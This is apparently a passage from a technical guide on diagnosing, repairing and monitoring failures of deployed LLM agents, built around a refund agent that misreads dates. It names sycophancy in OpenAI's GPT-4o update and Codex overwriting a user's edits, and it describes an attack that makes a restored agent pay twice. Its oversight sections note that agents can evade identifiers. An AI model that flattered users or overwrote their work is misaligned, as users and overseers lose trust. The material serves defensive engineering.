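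TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, allows several labelled errors in one trace. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one in 81.1% of its 143 traces, with an average of about four per trace. A benchmark that accepts only one answer for such a trace may mark a reasonable diagnosis as wrong.

### Checking each step against rules

A model that reads a whole log can overlook a small contradiction between two steps, so AgentRx looks for contradictions first. A model writes rules based on the tools' specifications, the company's policy if there is one, and the earlier steps of the run. The system checks each step against the rules that apply to it and records any violations with the evidence. A model judge then reads the run and the violations and picks the first step that explains the failure.

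In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, a shopping agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. Their system writes a rule that the number must match the tool's result, counts the options itself and finds a different number. For the grinder, a rule could require any delivery date the agent writes to match the order record. This would catch the mistake at step 4 if the rule used the correct date format.

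Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the exact step:

| Type of run | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incident management | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

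The AgentRx figures are for whichever version did best on each type of run, so they somewhat overstate its performance. The score for cloud incidents is high mostly because those runs are short. The rules helped most in customer service, the setting closest to the refund agent and the one that came with a written policy. A cheaper version, which writes its rules once from the complete run, cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

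A real violation can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. AgentRx attributed the failure to a much later step, where a safety filter had blocked the system.

### Results in 2026

Naagarajan and Streif report that the best published systems now identify the exact step at fault in about 52% of the shorter Who&When runs and 28% of the longer ones. Simple prompting still does much worse. *DeFA* (2026) applied the step-by-step method with three models, which identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of the runs and the exact step in 22% to 27%, but came within three steps of it in about 60%. Larger models don't reliably do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), commercial models were only modestly better than much smaller open-weight ones on the longer runs.

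A high score may also come from a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in three sets of customer-service runs. In most of those runs the agent had given up, and the labelling rule put the fault at the step where it gave up. For failures where replay could confirm a step, the same guess did little better than chance. An attribution tool should therefore have to beat simple guesses such as "the last step" on the same runs.

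Creating failures deliberately is one way to get more certain labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the cases where the run then failed. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this dataset that can reveal the answer. On another benchmark it examined, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, but only because it did better on the inserted errors. It did worse on the natural errors, which are the kind a deployer has to diagnose.

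### Editing a step and resuming the run

An engineer can test a suspected step directly by changing it and letting the run continue. AGDebugger, an interactive tool from 2025, lets a person rewind a multi-agent run, edit a message and resume from there. Ma and colleagues adapted it to build DoVer, which does this automatically:

1. A model divides the failed run into separate attempts at the task, each of which starts with a new plan.
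2. It names a suspected step in each attempt and gives a reason.
3. It rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step.
4. The system restores the state before the step and continues with the edited text. It does this three times for each edit.

On tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the edited runs succeeded, compared with 27.5% on a set of easier research tasks and 49.0% on maths problems. DoVer counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress.

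Most of DoVer's tests on Who&When tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit. In one case, DoVer's edit was an instruction for a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Adding a scroll-to-bottom tool and better PDF handling let DoVer solve three of the inconclusive cases.

A suspected step can be at fault even if correcting it doesn't fix the run, because the run may contain a second, independent mistake that also causes it to fail. "Refuted" is therefore too strong a word for some of these results.

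The edit should also be as small as possible. If the engineer changes step 4 to "The grinder arrived on March 4, so refuse the refund", a success shows only that the agent follows instructions. Changing just the date tests whether the misreading caused the refund. Canale and Soulis similarly let their diagnosing models replace one action but not send the agent any advice.

### Ruling out luck

An edited run can succeed by chance, because restarting gives the model another opportunity to choose correctly. DoVer did not compare its edited runs with runs restarted without an edit, so its success rates may include many such cases. *MASIF* (2026) made this comparison for seven combinations of agent system and task. In four of them, repairing a step clearly rescued more failed runs than restarting alone. But on the maths problems that DoVer also used, restarting alone rescued 42.1% of failed runs,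 and repairing a step did not clearly rescue more. DoVer's 49.0% success rate on those problems is therefore weak evidence that its edits helped, although the two studies' runs may differ in other ways.

Three attempts are too few to show reliably whether an edit works. If unedited runs succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least two of three succeed is *p*²(3 − 2*p*). This chance is only 3% when *p* is 10%, but it rises to 38% when *p* is 42%, so a useless edit would then often count as validated.

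A successful run can also be due to luck. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and more than half of the repeats failed. They also describe a rerun that appeared to fix a failure on a question about how often it snows on New Year's Eve in Chicago. The agent still couldn't find the weather data, but it guessed 30%, which was the accepted answer.

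The solution is to repeat the run with and without the edit, starting from the same state. For the grinder, the engineer might get these results, which are invented:

| Restart | Correct refusals in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| After step 4, with the misread date kept | 1 |
| After step 4, with the date corrected | 19 |
| Before step 4, with nothing changed | 12 |

The difference between 1 and 19 is too large to be plausibly explained by luck, so the date matters. In the last row, the agent reads the date again, and its 12 successes suggest that it misreads such dates roughly 40% of the time.

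When unedited runs often succeed, the engineer needs more runs to tell whether the edit helped. Distinguishing a 42% success rate from an 80% one takes about 22 edited and 22 unedited runs, by the sample-size formula for detecting drift.

Canale and Soulis built their benchmark around this control. They collected 62 persistent failures in simulated refund, recall and stock-control tasks, with a median of 59 steps. For each failure, 13 recent models each read the full run, chose one step and supplied a replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action at the same step. The score was the difference between the two success rates.

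The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest scored 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. Runs restarted at a random step with no edit succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had selected failures that tended to recur.

The control can also reveal harmful edits. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models rewrote the email, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five without the edit. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42. All five continuations then failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original amount.

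Unedited restarts can also help find the faulty step. If the run nearly always fails when restarted after step 10, but often succeeds from the beginning, the fault is probably in the first ten steps. If the engineer halves the range each time, she needs at most five restart points for a 20-step run. With 20 attempts at each, that is 100 attempts instead of the 400 needed to test every step. This works only if the agent sometimes gets the faulty step right. If it misreads every date of this kind, even a restart from step 1 will fail every time, and she has to use edits instead.

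### What a model's own explanation is worth

An agent's explanation of why it paid the refund may not describe what caused the error, because the model generates that explanation afterwards from the log. If the agent says it misunderstood the policy, the engineer can test this by adding a clearer policy to the context while keeping the misread date. If the agent still pays the refund in 19 of 20 attempts, the explanation is wrong.

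Asking agents to reflect on their failures didn't help much in Luan and colleagues' tests. They gave each system its failed answer, asked it to identify possible mistakes and let it try the task again, up to three times. This solved 4.3% of the failures, while retrying up to three times without reflection solved 6.9%. Using a separate critic model solved 3.7%. Luan and colleagues also tested their own method, which checked each step for signs of trouble and intervened at the suspicious one. It solved 20.2% of the failures with one intervention, compared with 3.7% for one intervention at a random step.

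Diagnoses also vary from one request to the next. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same 62 runs twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct either. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth in repairs. The differences in repair scores were small, however.

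*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of the field by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes patterns across runs and past diagnoses, which can make a cause plausible, from a controlled rerun, which tests what happens when that cause is changed.

A model's diagnosis can still save a lot of work. If it usually comes within three steps of the fault, the engineer can start by testing seven steps of the grinder run instead of all 20. At 20 edited and 20 unedited attempts per step, that is 280 attempts instead of 800.

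## Repairing the fault and checking that the repair works

The engineer now knows why the shop refunded the coffee grinder. The order tool writes dates with the day first, and the agent sometimes reads them with the month first. The agent is still serving customers, so she has to limit the harm before she repairs anything.

### Containing the harm

She can pause the agent, take away some of its tools, or roll back to an earlier version. Pausing it stops the harm but also stops the service. Taking away only the payment tool is often enough, because the agent can still answer questions and collect photographs while staff approve the refunds. A rollback is quick, but it helps only if a recent change caused the fault. If the order tool has always written dates this way, last month's version of the agent will misread them too.

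A rollback should restore everything that changed together. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration as one unit, because a model can depend on particular versions of the data and code around it. If the shop restores last month's prompt but keeps this month's tools, it will run a combination that nobody has tested.

Going back to an earlier version doesn't recover the $90. Wang, Wen and colleagues discuss compensating actions, which offset changes made in outside systems but can themselves fail. For example, the shop could ask the customer to return the money, but she might refuse. Restoring a saved state can also add to the loss. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent sends $500 to Bob, whose receipt service then returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. Once restored, the agent sends the money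 again under a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a separate transfer.

The engineer also has to find the other affected customers. The two readings of a date differ only when the day is 12 or lower and isn't the same number as the month, which is true of 132 dates a year. She should check refused refunds as well as paid ones, because the mistake can also hurt customers. For example, a delivery on April 3 appears as 03/04/2026, and an agent that reads this as March 4 would refuse a valid refund request on April 20.

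If the agent saved the wrong date in its memory, the engineer should copy the entry before deleting it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises isolating faulty data and tracing where it spread before repairing anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates much of this work. After a tool call, the agent uses the relevant rules to check for incidents, such as having just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory. If it finds one, it undoes the harm, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. In tests with three kinds of agent, this method detected over 90% of incidents, and the clean-up and the new rules each worked over 95% of the time. But the agent checks its own work, so if it misreads a date, it could misread it again during the check. The new rules can also be too broad. The paper's example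 rule blocks any plan to copy a file from a system directory to a user's folder, even if the file isn't sensitive.

### Choosing where to repair

| Place | Repair for the grinder fault | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the agent that the day comes first | Takes minutes and needs no new code | The model may ignore it, and it can affect other tasks |
| Harness | Calculate the days since delivery and block late refunds | Works the same way every time | Covers only conditions that a developer can write as code |
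| Tool | Return "4 March 2026" | Removes the ambiguity for every agent that uses the tool | Other programs may rely on the old format |
| Data | Correct wrong dates in the agent's memory | Stops later runs from using them | The agent can save new errors |
| Model | Switch to a model that misreads fewer dates | May fix faults that are hard to describe in a rule | Can change everything else the agent does |

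For the grinder, the engineer should change the tool and add the harness check as a second safeguard. Repairs in conventional code are also easier to verify. She can test the new date format on every day of the year in seconds, whereas testing a prompt repair may take hundreds of runs.

Developers often don't settle on where to repair a bug. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bugs that appear only when the harness handles a particular model output badly. The bugs came from public reports on two coding agents and two agent frameworks. Developers changed the harness in 62 cases and attributed the problem to the model in 39. In another 116, they discussed the bug without committing to where it should be repaired, and in 38 they didn't respond.

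Developers' responses depended on the type of bug. When the model had supplied unexpected tool arguments, developers changed the harness in 22 of 62 cases and blamed the model in five. Many of these changes made the harness check the arguments before running the tool. When the model had ignored instructions, they changed the harness in 11 of 67 cases and blamed the model in 22. In one of these, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had overwritten a user's edits. The user suggested checking the file's version before each write, but an OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the model needed to improve. A deployer that uses another company's model can't make that improvement, so it may still need an imperfect safeguard in the harness.

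*SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) collected fixes for 930 agent bugs from GitHub and developer forums, and only 5% to 7% of the fixes changed a prompt. Most of the bugs were coding errors, such as a missing step or an incompatible library version, so the figure is weak evidence about how to repair an agent that runs without errors but refunds the wrong item.

### How a prompt repair can damage other tasks

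A line added to the prompt goes into every model call, including calls unrelated to the fault. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five prompts with two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three kinds of task: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied text with citations, and following instructions about format or when to refuse. Each kind of task had 30 cases, and each model attempted every case once with each prompt. A case passed only if it met all its automatic checks.

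The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30. It leaves out a prompt with a short extra instruction, which changed little.

| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
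| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its score for cited answers from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have considered the change a clear success and released it. The same rules did not harm Llama's cited answers, so a prompt that is safe with one model may harm another's results.

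The smaller differences, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16, could be due to chance. The original prompts were deliberately minimal, so a team with a reasonable prompt should expect smaller gains in extraction. The checks for cited answers looked for citation marks and expected words but didn't test whether each claim was supported. Larger models may be less sensitive, but they can still be affected. Anthropic reversed its word limits for Claude Code after four days because they hurt coding.

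If the shop repairs the grinder fault by changing the prompt, it should rerun its whole fixed set of tasks, including those without dates. It should also test dates from other sources, because an agent that has learned that the day comes first might apply this to a courier's tracking page that puts the month first.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop has also repaired the fault that made the agent refund the coffee machine instead of the kettle in 2% of runs. The engineer repeats the test 100 times and sees no failures. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired agent would also get through 100 runs without a failure 13% of the time.

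To find out what *n* clean runs can rule out, she can reuse the formula for reproducing a failure. This time she solves it for the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, this gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the repaired application completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate has fallen from 2% to below 0.2%, the engineer needs 3/0.002 = 1,500 clean runs, which take about two hours at 5.1 seconds each.

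| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this calculation to a policy of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Public safety tests have the same problem. The largest of the eight reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

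If one of the engineer's runs fails, she needs about 2,370 runs in total, with no other failures, to support the same 0.2% limit. With two failures, she needs about 3,150. For a looser standard of a 5% limit with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. She should choose the number of runs and the failures allowed before she starts, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad repair extra chances to pass. A good repair can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is now 0.1%, the chance of 1,500 runs without a failure is only 22%.

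The runs must recreate the conditions in which the agent used to fail. If the 2% came from a 50% failure rate in the 4% of sessions with a long break, 1,500 runs without a break wouldn't show whether the repair works. If the engineer knows about the break and can recreate it, she needs only 60 runs, because an overall rate of 0.2% corresponds to a rate of 5% in those sessions, and 3/0.05 = 60.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating one customer's message 1,500 times shows only that the agent now handles that message. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate tests.

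Finally, the test has to detect the failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If a model judge catches only 45% of wrong refunds, 1,500 runs without a flag put the upper limit on the rate of wrong refunds at about 0.44%, rather than the 0.2% that would apply if the judge caught them all. The engineer knows the correct order for every test case, so she can avoid this problem by comparing it directly with the order that was refunded.

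### Releasing the repair in stages

Test cases never cover everything customers do, so the shop should release the repair gradually. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. The new version's payment tool must be a fake, or the shop will pay twice. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software for robots and similar agents, shadow running revealed 40% of all the regressions found, after tests in an isolated environment had missed them. Some involved unstable retries, which appeared only with live timing. Because customers are answering the old version, a shadow deployment can't show how they would respond to the new one.

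The next stage is a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of customers. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to limit the change to a subset, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a way to build that judgement into the release process. The shop should compare the canary group with customers on the old version over the same days, since a sale or a postal strike would affect both groups.

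At 1,000 sessions a day, a 5% canary gets 50 sessions a day. A new fault that affects 2% of them has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 149 sessions, or about three days. A fault that affects 0.2% of sessions would need 30 days for the same chance. The shop could therefore run the canary at 5% for three days, then at 25% for six, which gives a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. These times assume that staff check every canary session against the payment records. Reversed refunds and complaints would take weeks to arrive.

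The shop should decide beforehand what will stop the release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting such criteria for features that directly influence users' actions. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back automatically after events such as data leaks or an unusual pattern of tool calls. For the shop, a sudden doubling of refunds per session would be a sensible trigger. InfoQ reported that Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" after its own faults.

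*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) reports little research on how well staged releases work for models while their inputs are changing. The shop should keep watching after the full release for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive. For the grinder fault, it can also run a daily query for refunds paid more than 30 days after delivery and refunds refused within those 30 days.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

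A small release reveals only the problems that its measurements cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

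The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague concern.

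The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

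OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, which a model can raise by flattering them. The shop could make the same mistake if it judged its canary release by customer ratings. A customer who receives a refund she isn't entitled to will probably rate the agent well, so the version with the date fault could score higher.

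### When the old model is no longer available

OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o because it still had a copy. A deployer that rents a model can't do this once the provider stops serving the old version. Commey's results suggest that an old prompt may also work badly with the replacement model.

The shop should therefore prepare while both models are available. It can run its fixed tasks on each, save the outputs and adjust the prompt for the new model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes setting a separate baseline for each model before a migration. The shop should also keep a tested alternative model, ideally from another provider, with a prompt that works for it. If the old model disappears without warning and no alternative is ready, the safest temporary measure is to have staff approve every refund.

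Past conversations provide a more realistic test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers removed the old model's last reply from recent conversations and had a new model write a replacement. They used the new replies to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release, then compared the predictions with real use. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but a few were much further off. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

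When the test involved agents, another model imitated the tools, so the test couldn't change any real systems. When that model had access to the original run, the files and a database of past tool results, its imitations were almost impossible to tell from real runs. The shop could test a replacement model this way, using last month's refund requests and its copy of the order database.

Losing the old model also makes past failures harder to investigate. If the replacement handles the grinder request correctly, the shop's customers are safer, but the engineer won't have learned what caused the original error. To find out, she will have to rely on the outputs she saved.

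### Writing up the incident and keeping the test

Once the repair works, the engineer should save the grinder case as a permanent test, with the order record, the policy, the conversation and the date set to April 20. The correct result is a refusal. She should first run the test on the faulty version to make sure it fails. That version misreads the date about 40% of the time, so a single run would miss the fault more often than not, but six runs have a 95% chance of catching it. She also needs a matching case in which the customer qualifies, because an agent that refuses everyone would pass the first test.

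Wu concludes from a review of 15 silent failures that such tests are good at stopping known faults from returning but poor at predicting new ones. The existing checks would have fully prevented none of the failures and given a partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

A test for one incident may not stop the same mistake elsewhere. Wu added a missing import statement to one script, and two days later an automated editing tool introduced the same error in eight others. Wu now turns such lessons into general rules, and then into programs that scan the whole codebase for violations. By June 2026, no fault covered by a scan had returned, though some scans were only weeks old. The shop could similarly scan all its tools for dates in an ambiguous format.

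Wu also requires a written analysis before any repair, partly because an AI coding assistant can produce plausible fixes faster than anyone can check them. In one case, a problem that could have been solved by copying one file took five successive fixes. The analysis covers the chain of causes, the timeline and why the failure happened when it did. Wu recommends recording how long the failure went unnoticed and who found it. In the grinder case, part of the explanation is that a misread date matters only if it moves a delivery across the 30-day limit, so the agent may have misread many dates before one of them cost the shop money.

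## Who does the monitoring: central and distributed oversight

Other AI applications at the same company may also use the order tool behind the coffee grinder refund. An agent that arranges repairs could misread the same dates, and its team won't know about the fault unless somebody tells them. Whether anyone does depends on how the company divides up monitoring.

Under central oversight, one party watches everything. Under distributed oversight, each party watches its own part. Federated oversight mixes the two, with each party watching its own part under common rules and formats. A company has to choose among these for its own teams, and the same choice comes up between companies because the shop, its model provider and its payment service each have records of different parts of a run. NIST treats who should monitor as an open question.

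### Inside one organisation

Suppose the shop belongs to a retail group in which 20 teams each run an AI application. A central team could watch all of them through a gateway. That team would set up recording once, apply a single policy on private data, and be able to cut off any application's access to the model in an emergency. But it would miss everything that bypasses the gateway, including the refund payments. A gateway that stores every team's conversations is also a bigger target for attackers, and if it breaks down, all 20 applications may stop.

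If each product team watches its own application instead, the people reading the sessions also know the refund policy. A central reviewer might flag a refund on day 35 as a mistake, while the product team knows that the shop extended its return period over Christmas. The team can also pause the payment tool immediately, without explaining the problem to another department. But 20 teams will build 20 sets of alarms of varying quality, some teams will have nobody on duty at night, and all of them will be judging their own work.

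A federated arrangement could divide the work like this:

| Task | Central team | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Sets span names, privacy rules and retention periods | Adds details only it has, such as the order refunded |
| Defining failure | Keeps a short list of failure types that all teams use | Writes the specific rules, such as matching the refund to the complaint |
| Model judge | Runs the judge and checks for changes in its model | Labels sessions to measure the judge's errors |
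| Provider's model | Checks every hour whether it has changed | Runs its fixed tasks when it has |
| Stopping an agent | Can stop any application | Can stop its own |
| Testing the alarms | Introduces faults into test copies without warning | Confirms that the alert reached the person on duty |

### What pooling reveals and what it hides

A central team can combine signals that are too weak for any one team to notice. Suppose each of 20 teams handles 200 sessions a day, and a change in the provider's model raises the failure rate from 1% to 2% in all of them. A typical team's daily failures rise from two to four, but it would see four or more about one day in seven even if nothing had changed. The central team sees failures rise from 40 to 80, and the chance of 80 or more on a normal day is less than one in ten million.

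On a control chart with limits at three standard errors, a product team's alarm goes off at seven failures and the central team's at 59. On the first day after the change, each product team has an 11% chance of an alarm, while the central team has a 99% chance. On average, about two of the 20 product teams would get an alarm, and each would probably start looking for the fault in its own application.

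Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one team. If that team's failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, its daily failures rise from two to 20, but the central total rises only from 40 to 58. The central alarm would miss the fault on about half of the days. The central team should therefore chart each application separately as well as the total. However, 20 extra charts would together produce a false alarm about every 12 days.

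This assumes that the teams count failures accurately and in the same way. A total that adds one team's reopened tickets to another team's judge flags is hard to interpret. Scoring errors also make a real increase harder to detect. If every team used the model judge from the earlier example, with its 90% catch rate and 5% false-flag rate, a doubling of failures would raise the central total from about 234 flags to 268. The alarm limit would be about 279, so even the central team would probably not notice the doubling on the first day.

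There is little evidence on which arrangement works best in practice. The calculation leaves out, for example, how long a central team takes to find the person who can fix the problem. Individual incidents offer some support for both arrangements. Users noticed the Claude Code faults in spring 2026 before Anthropic's own tests detected them, but only Anthropic had the records that linked the faults to three separate changes. Some published advice, such as TrueFoundry's account of what a gateway can do, comes from vendors with an interest in the answer.

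A company could collect some evidence of its own by planting one fault in a shared tool and another in a single application, using test copies of both. It could then record who noticed each fault, how long that took, and how much longer it took for someone to stop the agent.

### What each party in the supply chain can see

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that the organisation that runs an agent can see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The table applies this to the wrong refund and adds the other parties involved.

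| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see | What it had in the wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of calls to its model, from many companies | What happened outside the model, and calls to other providers | The list of orders and the output naming order 1047 |
| Deployer | The whole run, if it records it | The inside of a rented model, and changes the provider makes to it | The complaint, the run and the payment record |
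| Tool provider, such as a payment service | Requests to its own service, from all its clients | The conversation that led to a request | A valid refund of $140 |
| Computing provider | The customer's account and how much computing it uses | What the programs are doing | A server working normally |
| User | Her own conversation and what happens afterwards | Tool calls and other people's sessions | A polite reply and, two weeks later, the wrong amount on her card statement |

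Only the deployer can compare the complaint with the payment, but the other parties see many companies at once. If a new model version starts to mishandle dates, the provider could find the pattern across thousands of deployers, just as the central team in the retail group can find it across 20 teams. But the provider would need to know which outputs were wrong, and deployers have most of that information. A contract may also forbid the provider from storing the text.

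This makes it valuable for companies to report faults to each other. When the shop finds that a provider's update has made its agent worse, it should send examples to the provider, with the time, model version and request identifier of each call.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

Chan and colleagues define "visibility" as information about "where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They assess three ways to increase it, presenting them as options that need further research. They use "deployer" to mean any organisation that runs an agent, or its underlying model, as a service for others, which can include the model provider.

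An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's outputs, such as a watermark in an image or a line in the header of a request to another service. Its designer must decide which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. Purchases and requests for large amounts of computing may need a label more than ordinary text does.

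Chan and colleagues propose that an identifier could link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's permissions, test results, past incidents and the organisations responsible for it. If the refund agent's requests carried such an identifier, the payment service could identify which version made a disputed payment. It could also refuse payments from a version with a known fault while still accepting those from the rest of the shop's software.

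Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that the organisation running the agent can block an action or pause it until the user approves. Nobody has to store the activity afterwards, and in 2024 some companies already offered model access without permanent logs, provided automatic abuse checks stayed on. The checks have to produce an immediate decision, so they work best for clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on certain tools. They can also combine information from several agents, which helps detect activity that may be harmless from one agent but could overload a service if thousands did it at once, such as moving money quickly between accounts.

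Activity logs record inputs and outputs for later investigation. A deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's log may be more useful for understanding the effects of the tool itself. Chan and colleagues note that some harm appears only after an agent has stopped running, and that a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory. An investigator may then need to join both agents' logs. In the case of the grinder fault, this would matter if a new version of the refund agent had inherited a misread date from the previous version's memory.

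These measures are easiest to apply when one company runs the agent as a service. They become harder when users run agents themselves:

| Measure | Agent run by a company as a service | Agent run by its user on rented machines | Agent run by its user on their own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company attaches it | The user adds it, perhaps because a tool or computing provider insists | The user adds it, perhaps because a tool provider insists |
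| Real-time monitoring | The company checks everything the agent takes in and sends out | Tool providers check requests to their services, and the computing provider may notice very large deployments | Tool providers check requests to their services |
| Activity log | The company can keep a complete one | The user may keep one, and tool providers have their own parts | The user may keep one, and tool providers have their own parts |

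A computing provider could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they have monitoring in place. A tool provider could refuse requests that lack an identifier from a trusted source, but an agent can avoid identifying itself by using a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest better tests for telling people from software, or requiring proof of identity for risky actions. Such tests are probably harder to design now, because agents have become much more capable since that paper was written.

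### Privacy and concentration of power

The log of an agent that books someone's travel, reads her email and deals with her bank describes much of her life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such data for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. A few firms dominate the cloud computing market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

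Conditions on access to tools could also concentrate power. If banks accepted requests only from agents run by a few approved companies, people would have to use those agents even if the agents logged too much or worked badly in the user's language. A fault in one of these agents would then affect far more people.

Chan and colleagues propose limiting how detailed the records are and how many of them any party can read. Regulators might receive only totals by default and have to justify a request for a named person's records. To reduce dependence on large companies, users who run their own agents could get free identifiers from an independent body, similar to the free security certificates that the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues for websites. Rules could also cover only tools with serious risks, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens.

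The retail group faces a smaller version of the same problem, because a central gateway could let a few employees read every conversation that 20 teams have with their customers, including messages about illness or debt. The group can avoid this and keep the benefits of pooling by having each team send daily counts to the centre and keep the conversation text within the team. The central team could then ask to read particular sessions when the counts suggest a shared fault.

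### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one anyone can download and run. If the shop runs one on its own machines, no outside provider has a record of the shop's calls. The shop also controls the model version, so nobody can replace the model without the shop knowing. It can record anything the serving software exposes and use the deterministic modes that make some failures easier to reproduce.

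An organization that runs its own copy of an open-weight model loses the monitoring that a model provider can do. A company that serves a model to thousands of customers may notice a fault or a pattern of misuse that no single customer could detect, and it can correct the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model normally receives no data about how others use it and can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so each deployer has to learn about a fault and replace its own copy.

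If the retail group runs one open-weight model for all 20 teams, the central team takes over part of the model provider's job. It should monitor the servers for problems like those that affected Anthropic in 2025, because nobody else will. It should also announce every change to the model or serving software, or the product teams will face the same unexplained declines they would with an outside provider.

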